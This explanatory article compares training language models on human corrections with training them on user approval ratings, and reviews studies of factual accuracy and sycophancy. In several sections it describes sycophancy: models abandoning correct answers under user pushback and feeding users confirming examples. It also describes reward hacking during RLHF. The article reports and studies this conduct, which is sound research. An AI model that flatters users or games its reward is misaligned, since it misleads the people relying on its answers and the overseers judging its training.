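# Training language models on human corrections or on user approval: effects on factual accuracy and sycophancy

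## What are corrections and approval ratings, and how does a model learn from each?

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further on human feedback to make its answers more useful.

A correction is an improved version that a person writes to replace a model's answer, or part of it. An approval rating is a one-click signal, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, that a person liked or disliked an answer. Either can come from a labeler, whom a company pays to write, correct, rate or compare answers under instructions, or from a user, who is using the model for their own purposes. Corrections take more effort than ratings and sometimes require expertise. The practical question is whether that effort makes a model's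 answers more accurate, and whether ratings train the model to please people.

### One wrong answer and the records it can leave

Suppose someone asks a model who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and what she won it for. The model answers, "Marie Curie. She won it in 1911, for discovering radium." The name is right, but the year and the reason belong to her second prize, in chemistry. Her first was a share of the 1903 physics prize, for research on radioactivity.

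That one exchange can leave any of these behind as training data:

- A thumbs-down. It attaches a single "bad" to the whole answer, including the part that was right, and would look the same if the person had merely found the answer too short.
- A written complaint, say "1911 was her second one." This points at the error without supplying the right year.
- A full corrected answer: "Marie Curie. She shared the 1903 physics prize, for research on radioactivity."
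- A correction of only the false words, which swaps "1911" for "1903" and "discovering radium" for "research on radioactivity" and leaves the rest alone.
- A preference pair: two answers to the same question, with one marked as better.

Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If the model's other attempt were "Marie Curie, in 1903, for discovering radium," a labeler should prefer it to the first attempt, even though it is still half wrong.

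Researchers at Meta gathered most of these records on the same replies for *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022). Paid crowdworkers talked to chatbots, most of which could search the internet, and marked each reply satisfactory or unsatisfactory. For each unsatisfactory reply, they described what was wrong and chose whether the bot needed a better search query, better use of the search results, or something else. They wrote an improved reply only if they chose "something else". The first round of training data holds 38,523 bot replies. Workers marked 19,868 satisfactory and rewrote 6,601, about a third of the unsatisfactory ones.

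Users give much less feedback outside the laboratory. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* that people chatting with Meta's public BlenderBot 3 gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 5–6% of its messages. The researchers also consider it unnatural to ask users to write a correction every time the bot makes a mistake.

### Learning from the corrected answer

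The most direct use of a correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce a given answer word by word. Write $x$ for the question, $y^*$ for the corrected answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}).$$

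At each position $t$, the loss uses the probability the model gives to the next token of the correction, given the question and the tokens before it. If the model gives "1903" a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the same token adds 0.11.

The formula doesn't include the original wrong answer, so "1911" becomes less likely only because "1903" becomes more likely. Every token has the same weight, so "Marie" counts as much as the year. The formula also has no term for factual accuracy, so if the person correcting had written "1905", it would have trained the model to say "1905".

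### Learning from ratings

A thumbs-down gives the model no answer to copy, so learning from ratings usually takes two stages, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first stage trains a separate model, the reward model, to score answers the way people judged them. The second trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can leave on a reply. Their reward model outputs a probability $p_\phi(x,y)$ that reply $y$ will get a heart, and they fitted it with the standard loss for yes-or-no data (binary cross-entropy):

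$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}}(\phi) = -\big[\,s \log p_\phi(x,y) + (1-s)\log\big(1-p_\phi(x,y)\big)\big],$$

where $s$ is 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. A zero here means only that nobody left a heart. It covers the reply that annoyed someone, the reply that nobody bothered to rate, and the correct but dull one.

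Many reward models learn from preference pairs instead. For these, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe. It assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends on the gap between their scores, and so minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

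where $r_\phi$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap counts. Two false answers can both get high scores, so long as the less bad one gets the higher.

In stage two the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

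The second term penalizes the model for moving its distribution over answers away from that of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those that people judged. On very different answers, it can become easy to get high scores without achieving what the scores are meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking. Han and colleagues kept such a penalty and added two more reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which they had fitted to comparisons by paid annotators.

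### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a known fact about the objective above, that for any reward $r$ the best possible model is

$$Z(x)\,\pi_r(y\mid x) = e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Write $g(y)$ for the rise in an answer's log-probability from the starting model to the trained one. Turn the equation round and the reward becomes $\beta\,g(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would be hopeless, since it sums over every possible answer. But the pairwise loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, with $g_\theta$ for the rise under the model in training, is

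$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Training widens the gap between how much more likely the better answer has become since training began and how much more likely the worse one has become. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on its updates.

For the Curie question, let the correction be the better answer and the original the worse one. At the start of training, neither answer's probability has changed, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.31 if the correction becomes $e^5$ (about 148) times more likely and the original becomes $e^5$ times less likely. It also falls to 0.31 if the correction becomes $e^5$ times *less* likely and the original becomes $e^{15}$ times less likely. So DPO on a true correction does not by itself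 guarantee that the model becomes more likely to give the true answer, whereas SFT acts on that probability directly.

A single edit can provide training data for all of these methods. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, consider writing and coding assistants whose users fix a draft because they need it. The edited text can serve as an SFT target. The edited and original texts also form a preference pair, which helps when the edited text still isn't very good. Reinforcement learning can also train the model to reduce the amount of editing users do. The amount of editing is a better signal for style than for fact, because changing 1911 to 1903 alters only a token or so, while rewording a true sentence can alter many.

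Corrections of only the false words fit pairs especially well. In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues work with models that describe images. They split the difference between a good and a bad answer into the quality people care about, shallow features that happen to go along with it, and random variation in wording. Two answers that a model writes separately differ in all three respects. If a labeler changes only the false segments, most of the difference that remains is the part worth learning. Their labelers did this for about 1,400 prompts, and the resulting answers averaged 64.4 words with 2.65 corrected segments. In place of the ordinary log-probability of an answer, their version of DPO then uses a weighted one:

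$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

Here $N$ is the token count with corrected tokens counted $\gamma$ times. "1903" now has more weight than "Marie", which addresses one of the problems with plain SFT described above.

### Learning from single labels and from complaints

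Thumbs in the wild don't come in pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named after the psychologists' theory that people judge gains and losses against a reference point, needs only answers with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". Let $r_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ be how much likelier the answer has become, and let $z_0$ be the model's general drift from its starting point, which the method estimates on each small batch of examples. Then

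$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

$\lambda_y$ is the weight on an example: $\lambda_D$ for good examples and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones. Training pushes the increase in a liked answer's log-probability above the model's general drift, $z_0$, and pushes a disliked answer's below it. Shifting the whole distribution to favor liked answers also raises $z_0$, so it doesn't improve the training objective.

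Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran a useful test of the form of feedback. They took one set of preference pairs, split each pair into a "good" and a "bad" example, and trained the same starting model both ways. On grade-school mathematics problems DPO scored 40.0 and KTO 53.5. With only one answer kept from each pair, KTO still scored 50.0. The loss function changed along with the labels, so the gain can't go to the labels alone. Still, it is hard to maintain after this that single marks are simply too poor a signal to learn from. (The experiment involved no corrections, so it leaves open how either form compares with a rewritten answer.)

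In KTO, if training on the rest of the data has pushed the model strongly away from an answer labelled "good", that example's influence shrinks towards zero. This protects against mistaken ratings, but it can also discard a true answer that most of the data contradicts.

Complaints are the awkward case, since they contain information but no answer. Xu and colleagues simply trained the model to reproduce the complaint, with special markers so that it would not mistake complaining for replying. Shi and colleagues trained a second model to turn a bad reply plus a complaint into a better reply. A more recent method, in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), reads the original answer twice, with and without the user's follow-up message, and compares each token's probability with the message, $q_i$, to its probability without it, $p_i$:

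$$\log q_i - \log p_i.$$

After a user complains that "1911 was her second one", the probability of "1911" should drop while that of "Marie" hardly changes, so the complaint acts rather like a correction of the false words. But this signal depends on the model's own reaction to the complaint, so it penalises the true token if the user is wrong and the model defers anyway.

### Three differences in one comparison

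Labelers' verified rewrites differ from users' raw thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in the form of the feedback, its source, and whether anyone checked it, so comparing the two changes all three at once. Each can vary separately, and most of the combinations below already exist.

| Form | Source | Checked? | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Labeler | Yes | Yu and colleagues' rewrites of false segments, with the image to check against |
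| Correction | Labeler | No | Xu and colleagues' improved replies |
| Correction | User | Yes | Plausible: users' corrections that an editor confirms against a source |
| Correction | User | No | Plausible: edits in a writing assistant's logs, the setting of Misra and colleagues |
| Rating | Labeler | Yes | Plausible: marks that labelers give with the answer key open |
| Rating | Labeler | No | Xu and colleagues' satisfactory/unsatisfactory marks |
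| Rating | User | Yes | The DEMO test set in Shi and colleagues: 923 replies from a public chatbot, which crowdworkers verified |
| Rating | User | No | Han and colleagues' hearts |

The "checked" column is crude. Xu and colleagues had other crowdworkers review the conversations, and found that 90.4% of the conversations completed their task, but this is a much weaker test than checking each rewritten reply against a source. The table has no separate rows for preference pairs because they can belong to either form. One kind of pair ranks a correction above the original reply. Another records a labeler's choice between two of the model's own replies, which is closer to a rating.

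People commonly compare the first row with the last. Those rows differ in three ways, so if the first produces better results, nobody can tell which difference caused the improvement. Isolating the effect of the form of feedback requires two rows that differ only in form, such as the two that Xu and colleagues collected from the same workers on the same replies.

### False, flattering, or both

Factual accuracy is how closely a model's statements agree with the facts, measured against sources or known answers. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for falsehoods that a model states with high confidence. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or giving way to a user at the expense of truth or sound judgement.

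The Curie answer is false but not sycophantic, because the person asking had expressed no view to agree with. If they had added "I think it was the 1911 prize", and a model that otherwise says 1903 had then said 1911, the answer would be both false and sycophantic.

A chatbot can be sycophantic without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each round, participants stated a guess and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fit the rule. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has received a true example but learned nothing about whether the guess is too narrow. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with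 29.5% when sequences were picked at random, regardless of the guess. The default did worse because examples chosen to fit a guess will fit it whether or not it is right, but a person who takes them for independent evidence grows surer with each one.

It is debatable whether the default chatbot was sycophantic or just unimaginative, since a version that Batista and Griffiths told to validate people enthusiastically did somewhat better, at 11.8%. Either way, every line of such a conversation would pass a fact-check.

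Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by target and openness. A model can defer to a user's position, on a checkable claim or a matter of opinion, or it can flatter the user's abilities or feelings. It can do either openly or through tone, omission and choice of evidence. Of the 70 papers, 44 study open deference on checkable claims, and only 11 study the less open form, in which a model leaves a false premise unchallenged. Results can therefore depend on which behaviour a benchmark tests. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark built on factual rebuttals, but the least on another built on advice and social validation.

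### Giving way and being corrected

Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. The experts gave the highest rating to changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushes back. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, call this "regressive" sycophancy, and they call it "progressive" when a model moves from a wrong answer to the right one after an objection. They found sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases, but only 14.7% of cases were regressive. In the other sycophantic cases the model ended up right, and it seems odd to count that against it. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, likewise object that *SycEval* merges justified changes of mind with capitulation. Under their own scoring rules, a model fails if it drops a supported position merely because the user insists, or if it keeps its position when the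 user's evidence shows that the user is right.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) turns the distinction into two measurable sets. Let $\hat y_0$ be the model's first answer, $\hat y_1$ its answer after the user responds, and $y^*$ the right one. The user's response is either bare pushback $f_p$, with no new information, or relevant evidence $f_e$:

$$\text{unsupported yielding: } \hat y_0 = y^*,\; \hat y_1(f_p) \neq y^* \qquad\qquad \text{rational updating: } \hat y_0 \neq y^*,\; \hat y_1(f_e) = y^*$$

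If the model says 1903, the user replies "no, 1911" without giving evidence, and the model gives in, that is unsupported yielding. But if the model says 1911 and the user quotes the 1903 prize citation, the model should change its answer.

Some cases fall in between. A model might change a wrong answer to the right one only because the user insisted, or abandon a right answer because the user gave convincing but invented evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) deliberately tests the second case, using rebuttals that range from a flat contradiction to a made-up journal citation, and counts every change away from the correct answer as regressive. This definition is broader than unsupported yielding, so rates based on the two definitions shouldn't be compared directly.

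The distinction also affects what counts as a fix for sycophancy, because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on regressive sycophancy but would be impossible to correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested system prompts against sycophancy and, on open-weight models, direct adjustment of internal activations. These methods made models less likely to adopt the user's view, but also less likely to adopt the view of a source described as reliable. The two drops were strongly correlated, at 0.87 for frontier models.

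### The claim under examination

The claim is that corrections make models more accurate and less sycophantic than raw approval does. The objectives above give a reason to expect this. A correction puts the missing fact into the training data, while an approval rating records only that someone was pleased, and people are sometimes pleased by agreement. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. A public example of this concern is the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

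Expert opinion is not a controlled comparison, though, and the claim combines several things. Accuracy and sycophancy can change independently, so each needs its own measurements. Tests of sycophancy also need to check whether a model changes its answer when it has good reason to, as well as whether it caves to pressure. The word "raw" also matters a good deal. If thumbs ratings from labelers with an answer key improved a model as much as written corrections from labelers with the same key, the improvement would be due to the key rather than the corrections.

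## Do corrections improve answers more than ratings do?

Isolating the effect of the form of feedback requires a dataset in which the same people rate and correct the same answers. Xu and colleagues built one, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), and trained two chatbots on it. Both had about 3 billion parameters and were far weaker than the chatbots people use in 2026, so the percentages below don't describe current systems. The design is still useful because the labelers, the conversations and the level of checking are the same for both kinds of feedback, which therefore differ mainly in form and amount.

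### One set of workers, two chatbots

The researchers collected 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas or choosing gravel for a driveway, from 152 crowdworkers. Workers then asked a chatbot for help with a task and gave feedback after every reply. If a worker supplied a better reply, search query or source passage, the conversation continued as though the chatbot had produced it, so an early mistake didn't spoil the rest of the conversation.

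One chatbot, BlenderBot 2, searches the internet and writes its reply directly from the results. The other, SeeKeR, first writes out the relevant knowledge and then bases its reply on it.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the chatbot on the rewritten replies. For ratings, the simplest method was reranking, in which a small classifier learns to predict whether a worker would be satisfied with a reply. The chatbot drafts several replies and sends the one the classifier scores highest. A more elaborate method, DIRECTOR, steers the chatbot as it writes. New workers then talked to each version, and the researchers counted the replies that workers marked as good.

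| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Ratings, by reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, by DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written complaints | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrected search queries and source passages | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrected queries and passages, plus ratings, by DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Training on corrected replies scored 2.5 points higher than the best use of ratings on BlenderBot 2, but 3.3 points lower on SeeKeR. Either gap could be due to chance, because the published significance tests compare each method with the chatbot before feedback training, not with the other methods. Workers also scored each conversation out of five, and SeeKeR's scores were similar with no feedback (3.52), corrected replies (3.47) and DIRECTOR (3.48).

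The order may flip because ratings mostly help a chatbot choose among replies it can already produce. About half of SeeKeR's replies were good, so there was often a good one to choose. Only a third of BlenderBot 2's replies were good, so it may have had more to gain from replies it would not have written itself. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and two chatbots are too few to settle it.

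The training data also contained far fewer corrections than ratings, since workers rated every reply but rewrote only about one in six. Corrections still improved answers about as much as ratings did, although each correction took a worker longer.

### How DIRECTOR uses a rating

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, started from a gap in ordinary language-model training, which has no use for examples of what not to write. Their model has two outputs that share almost all of its parameters. At each step, one gives the usual probability of every possible next token. The other gives, for every possible next token, the probability that the text belongs to the desired class (here, replies that satisfy the worker) if it continues that way. The model draws its next token from the product:

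$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\;P_{\text{class}}(\text{good}\mid x_{1:t})^{\gamma},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\gamma$ sets how much the classifier counts. With $\gamma = 0$ this is an ordinary language model.

For the earlier question about Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize, the language model might give "1911" a probability of 0.6 and "1903" a probability of 0.4, while the classifier gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so "1903" becomes the more likely answer, with a probability of 0.73 after rescaling.

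Reranking only chooses among finished drafts, so if every draft wrongly says 1911, the one it picks will be wrong too. In an earlier test on self-contradiction by Arora and colleagues, an independent classifier passed 77.0% of the original chatbot's replies, 87.0% after reranking and 92.1% with DIRECTOR.

In the FITS experiments, replies that workers marked good trained both of the model's outputs, and replies they marked bad trained only the classifier. A thumbs-down on the Curie answer labels "Marie" as bad along with "1911", and the classifier can learn that "Marie" is acceptable only if the name appears in enough good replies elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is the main theoretical argument for corrections, because comparing the original answer with the corrected one shows where the error is.

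DIRECTOR is also trained differently from RLHF models, which limits what we can learn from FITS about approval training. In RLHF, the language model generates answers and shifts towards whatever scores well, so training repeatedly reinforces answers that benefit from flaws in the scoring. Both of DIRECTOR's outputs instead learn from a fixed set of labelled replies, so its training lacks this feedback loop.

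### Correcting what the chatbot looked up

Training SeeKeR on better search queries and passages improved its replies more than training it on rewritten replies. The first method produced 56.7% good replies, compared with 52.2% for the second. The share of replies that workers blamed on a bad search query fell from 11.9% to 8.6%.

This makes sense for a chatbot that relies on search results, because a better query may teach it how to search for resorts, while a rewritten reply about a resort in Nassau teaches it a little about that one resort. The gain was smaller for BlenderBot 2, at 1.7 points, and workers blamed its use of search results slightly more often than before (20.8% of replies, up from 18.6%). BlenderBot 2 has no separate step for writing out the relevant passage, so the researchers had to train it to produce the passage as if it were a reply, with special markers to distinguish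 the two.

Both chatbots did best when DIRECTOR's language-model output was trained on corrected queries and passages and its classifier was trained on ratings. On BlenderBot 2, these corrections alone added 8.8 points over no feedback, ratings alone added 4.6, and the two together added 13.8. The combined gain is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, so the two kinds of feedback seem to have carried almost entirely different information. They overlapped more on SeeKeR, where corrections added 7.4 points, ratings 6.2, and both together 9.8. Besides the corrections' examples of what to write, bad ratings provide examples of what to avoid, including in the many cases where nobody wrote anything better.

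### What counted as a good reply

In FITS, a reply was "good" if it satisfied a crowdworker, and nobody checked whether it was true. A fluent falsehood could pass, since labelers miss errors too. The best system, which had 175 billion parameters and used corrections of queries and passages, gave good replies 64.8% of the time, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even this system made factual errors. The experiment also didn't measure sycophancy, so it can't show whether the versions trained on ratings became more agreeable.

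The corrected replies were not a random sample of the bad ones, since workers rewrote only those whose main fault was neither the search query nor the use of the results. Many factual errors presumably come from exactly those two faults. If so, training on rewritten replies left out much of the material most relevant to accuracy, and the 40.3% and 52.2% in the table may understate what rewriting every bad reply would achieve. (Shi and colleagues later tried to fill this kind of gap with JUICER, their method for turning complaints into corrections.)

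The comparison also has a bias in the other direction, in favor of corrections. The researchers could supplement the SFT data with replies that workers had rated good, using a weight chosen on validation data. The "corrected replies" method could therefore use some of the information in the ratings as well as the corrections.

Finally, every worker was paid, wrote in English and lived in the United States. FITS holds the source of feedback constant, so it tests the form of feedback, but it doesn't measure how ordinary users' corrections would compare with their ratings. Xu and colleagues expect that asking the public for detailed feedback would put some people off using the chatbot.

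### Corrections of image descriptions

Yu and colleagues did count false statements in image descriptions. Such descriptions are convenient to check because the labeler can look at the image and see, for example, whether it shows a second dog.

They give two arguments against rankings. Long descriptions tend to have different faults, so labelers often can't agree which of two is better. And even a clear ranking doesn't reveal the right answer. If both descriptions give the wrong time on a clock, for example, preferring one doesn't reveal what the clock shows. Their three-way split of a preference points to two further problems. A model that learns the shallow features will reward hack, and random variation in wording, though it doesn't bias the model, means that training needs more data.

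Their weighted version of DPO counts each corrected token five times ($\gamma = 5$). An average answer has 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. If each segment is three words long, corrected words make up about 12% of the answer but about 41% of its weighted score.

They applied this to a model called Muffin, and human annotators marked the hallucinations in its answers to 146 prompts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

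| Version of the model | Answers with any hallucination | Rate | Rate for false objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 109 of 146 | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| After training on human-answered questions only | 95 of 146 | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| After training on corrections with ordinary DPO | 84 of 146 | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| After training on corrections with weighted DPO | 81 of 146 | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction, is the relative fall in the share of answers with false objects, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of answers with any type of hallucination fell by about 26% in relative terms and remained above half.

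The full recipe also included fine-tuning on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with answers from people. This step involved no corrections, and it alone lowered the count from 109 to 95, half of the total improvement. It produced most of the improvement on numbers (how many people, how many chairs) but did not reduce false objects. That reduction seems to have come from the corrections.

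The special loss added little. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections scored only three answers lower, and it did better on numbers. This makes sense because DPO uses the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Every token before the first edit has the same probability in both answers, so those tokens cancel, and later unchanged tokens approximately cancel. Training on a pair that differs only in its false words therefore already concentrates on those words, even without special weighting.

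In a separate test, Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with about 2,200 human rankings that another project had collected for its own model, LLaVA-RLHF. Their model trained on only 200 corrections hallucinated at a similar rate to the one trained on all the rankings.

The form of the feedback probably doesn't explain all of this elevenfold advantage. The labelers and prompts were different. The units also differ, because 200 corrected answers contain about 530 corrected segments, each of which someone had to find and fix. Finally, the corrections were made to Muffin's own answers, while the rankings covered answers from elsewhere.

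It can matter a lot whether the training answers are ones the model would itself produce. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) found that DPO relies heavily on such "on-policy" data. Its method starts from expert corrections and brings both the original and the corrected answers on-policy before applying DPO. With 4,800 samples, it beat other DPO methods on more than half of the hallucination benchmarks. Those methods generally need over 10,000 samples.

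Yu and colleagues' results also hint that corrections of one model's answers help a different model less. Training Muffin on corrections of its own answers cut its hallucination rate from 65.1% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about 15%. Training LLaVA on the same corrections cut its rate by only 5.9% in relative terms. A fairer comparison of rankings and corrections would have had the same labelers do both for Muffin's answers to the same prompts.

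### Revising an answer or choosing between two

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran something close to that test on text, with a model in place of the labelers. They used 32,000 prompts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In one arm, which used a method they call CLAIR, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo minimally revised Llama's answer, and the revision was ranked above the original. In another arm, GPT-4-turbo chose the better of two answers that Llama had written. It had comparable instructions in both arms, to look for clarity, correctness and engagement. The two arms therefore differed in the form of the feedback but not its source, and nobody checked GPT-4-turbo's output in either.

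They also needed a training objective suited to revisions. As the earlier example with $e^5$ and $e^{15}$ showed, DPO looks only at the gap between two answers, and can succeed while making the better answer less likely. One of their alternatives, APO-zero, handles each answer separately. With $g_\theta(y)$ again for the rise in an answer's log-probability since training began, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(y_l)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(y_w)\big),$$

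which pushes the better answer up and the worse one down. In the two Curie cases to which DPO gave the same loss, APO-zero gives $-0.24$ if the true answer rises and $-0.20$ if it falls, so it favours the rise.

The comparison used MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. It is one of the few text comparisons that measure factual accuracy at least in part; some of the questions test mathematics or common-sense reasoning instead. The table gives the best improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, on two editions of the test.

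| Source of the training pairs | June edition, best method | June, DPO | August edition, best method | August, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's answer | +7.65 | +0.55 | +5.95 | +5.05 |
| GPT-4-turbo picks the better of two Llama answers | +4.65 | +4.00 | +5.35 | +5.20 |
| Existing judgements of other models' answers | +2.70 | +1.10 | +4.80 | +4.30 |
| GPT-4-turbo writes a new answer, ranked above Llama's | +2.45 | −5.00 | +5.05 | −3.10 |

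Revisions did best on both editions, but their lead over simple choices was 3 points in June and only 0.6 in August. The lead disappeared with DPO, the most familiar method. These figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training. Averaged over all the checkpoints, the best June gains were 2.93 points for revisions and 1.60 for choices.

The bottom row bears most directly on the argument that corrections show which words were wrong. Here GPT-4-turbo also supplies the better answer, but writes it from scratch, so it differs from Llama's in structure, tone and length as well as in content. Word overlap with the original answers was 24%, compared with 43% for the revisions. Training on these pairs with DPO made the model worse than it was before training. With APO-zero, June scores fell by 1.70 points, whereas training on the revisions had raised them by 7.65. Evidently, preference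 training needs the better answer to differ from the worse one in the right places, because the model learns from any difference between them, including tone and length.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also split their pairs into single answers labeled "desirable" or "undesirable", then trained on those with KTO, the method for unpaired ratings from the previous section, and with an unpaired variant of their own. The best June gain from revisions fell from 7.65 to 3.75 points, while the gain from choices fell only from 4.65 to 4.35. So more than half of the gain from revisions depended on keeping each one paired with the original. A company that stored each correction as a thumbs-up answer, separate from the original, might lose much of that gain.

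The effect on factual accuracy varied by type of question, and among the three largest groups of questions in the test, the model trained on revisions scored highest only on TriviaQA. On that group, which tests general knowledge, the starting model scored 34.3, the model trained on choices 42.4 and the one trained on revisions 49.2. On MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, the same three models scored 43.7, 42.0 and 39.0, so both methods lowered accuracy, revisions more so. On DROP, which tests reading and simple arithmetic, both methods helped, but choices helped more (64.3 against 58.7).

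GPT-4-turbo is also a much stronger model than Llama-3-8B, so its revisions can add facts that Llama lacks, while a choice between two Llama answers can only favor facts that one of them already contains. Human corrections have the same advantage, but only to the extent that the person correcting has knowledge the model lacks.

### Human edits of text answers

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents Nvidia's collection of 14,461 text answers edited by people. The researchers recruited over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries. Three to five of them commented on each answer, and other annotators then edited it in line with the comments. The researchers encouraged commenters to check facts online and banned the use of language models. The researchers left out answers that most commenters had called perfect, and those called "not helpful", which would have needed complete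 rewriting. The edits therefore cover answers that were already mostly all right.

Wang and colleagues trained one model to comment on answers and another to edit them, both imitating the annotators, rather than using the edits to train a chatbot in the usual way. They ran both models on each new answer before the user would see it. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which another model judges the answers, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8 and a stronger Nvidia model's from 85.0 to 87.0.

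Their experiments don't include a model trained on ratings of the same answers, but one comparison comes fairly close. The researchers had the Nvidia model write 16 answers and used a reward model to pick the best, which scored 88.5. They then used about the same amount of computation on 8 answers, with comments and edits for each, and had the same reward model pick from the edited versions. The edited answer it picked scored 91.0. As with FITS, corrections and ratings together beat ratings alone.

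After SFT, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear problems. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the training loss, which weights every token equally. A human edit keeps most of the original words, so a model that copies the original already predicts most of the edit correctly. The researchers then trained a reward model on 3,274 examples to score a good edit above both a bad edit and no edit. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

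The main measures in *HelpSteer3* are all scores for general helpfulness from model judges, and none tests factual accuracy directly. The closest evidence is a small human trial on 50 prompts, 44 of which gave valid comparisons. Annotators preferred the edited answers in 16 cases and the unedited ones in 7, and found the rest about equal. The main reasons they gave included factuality, coherence and conciseness.

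Translation is another useful source of human corrections, because professional translators routinely fix machine output before publication. Usually only the corrected version is kept, but *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues for keeping the machine's version as well. Someone who rewrites a translation does so to improve it, so their preference for the new version is reliable almost by definition, whereas someone comparing two plausible translations may waver between the more fluent and the more faithful one.

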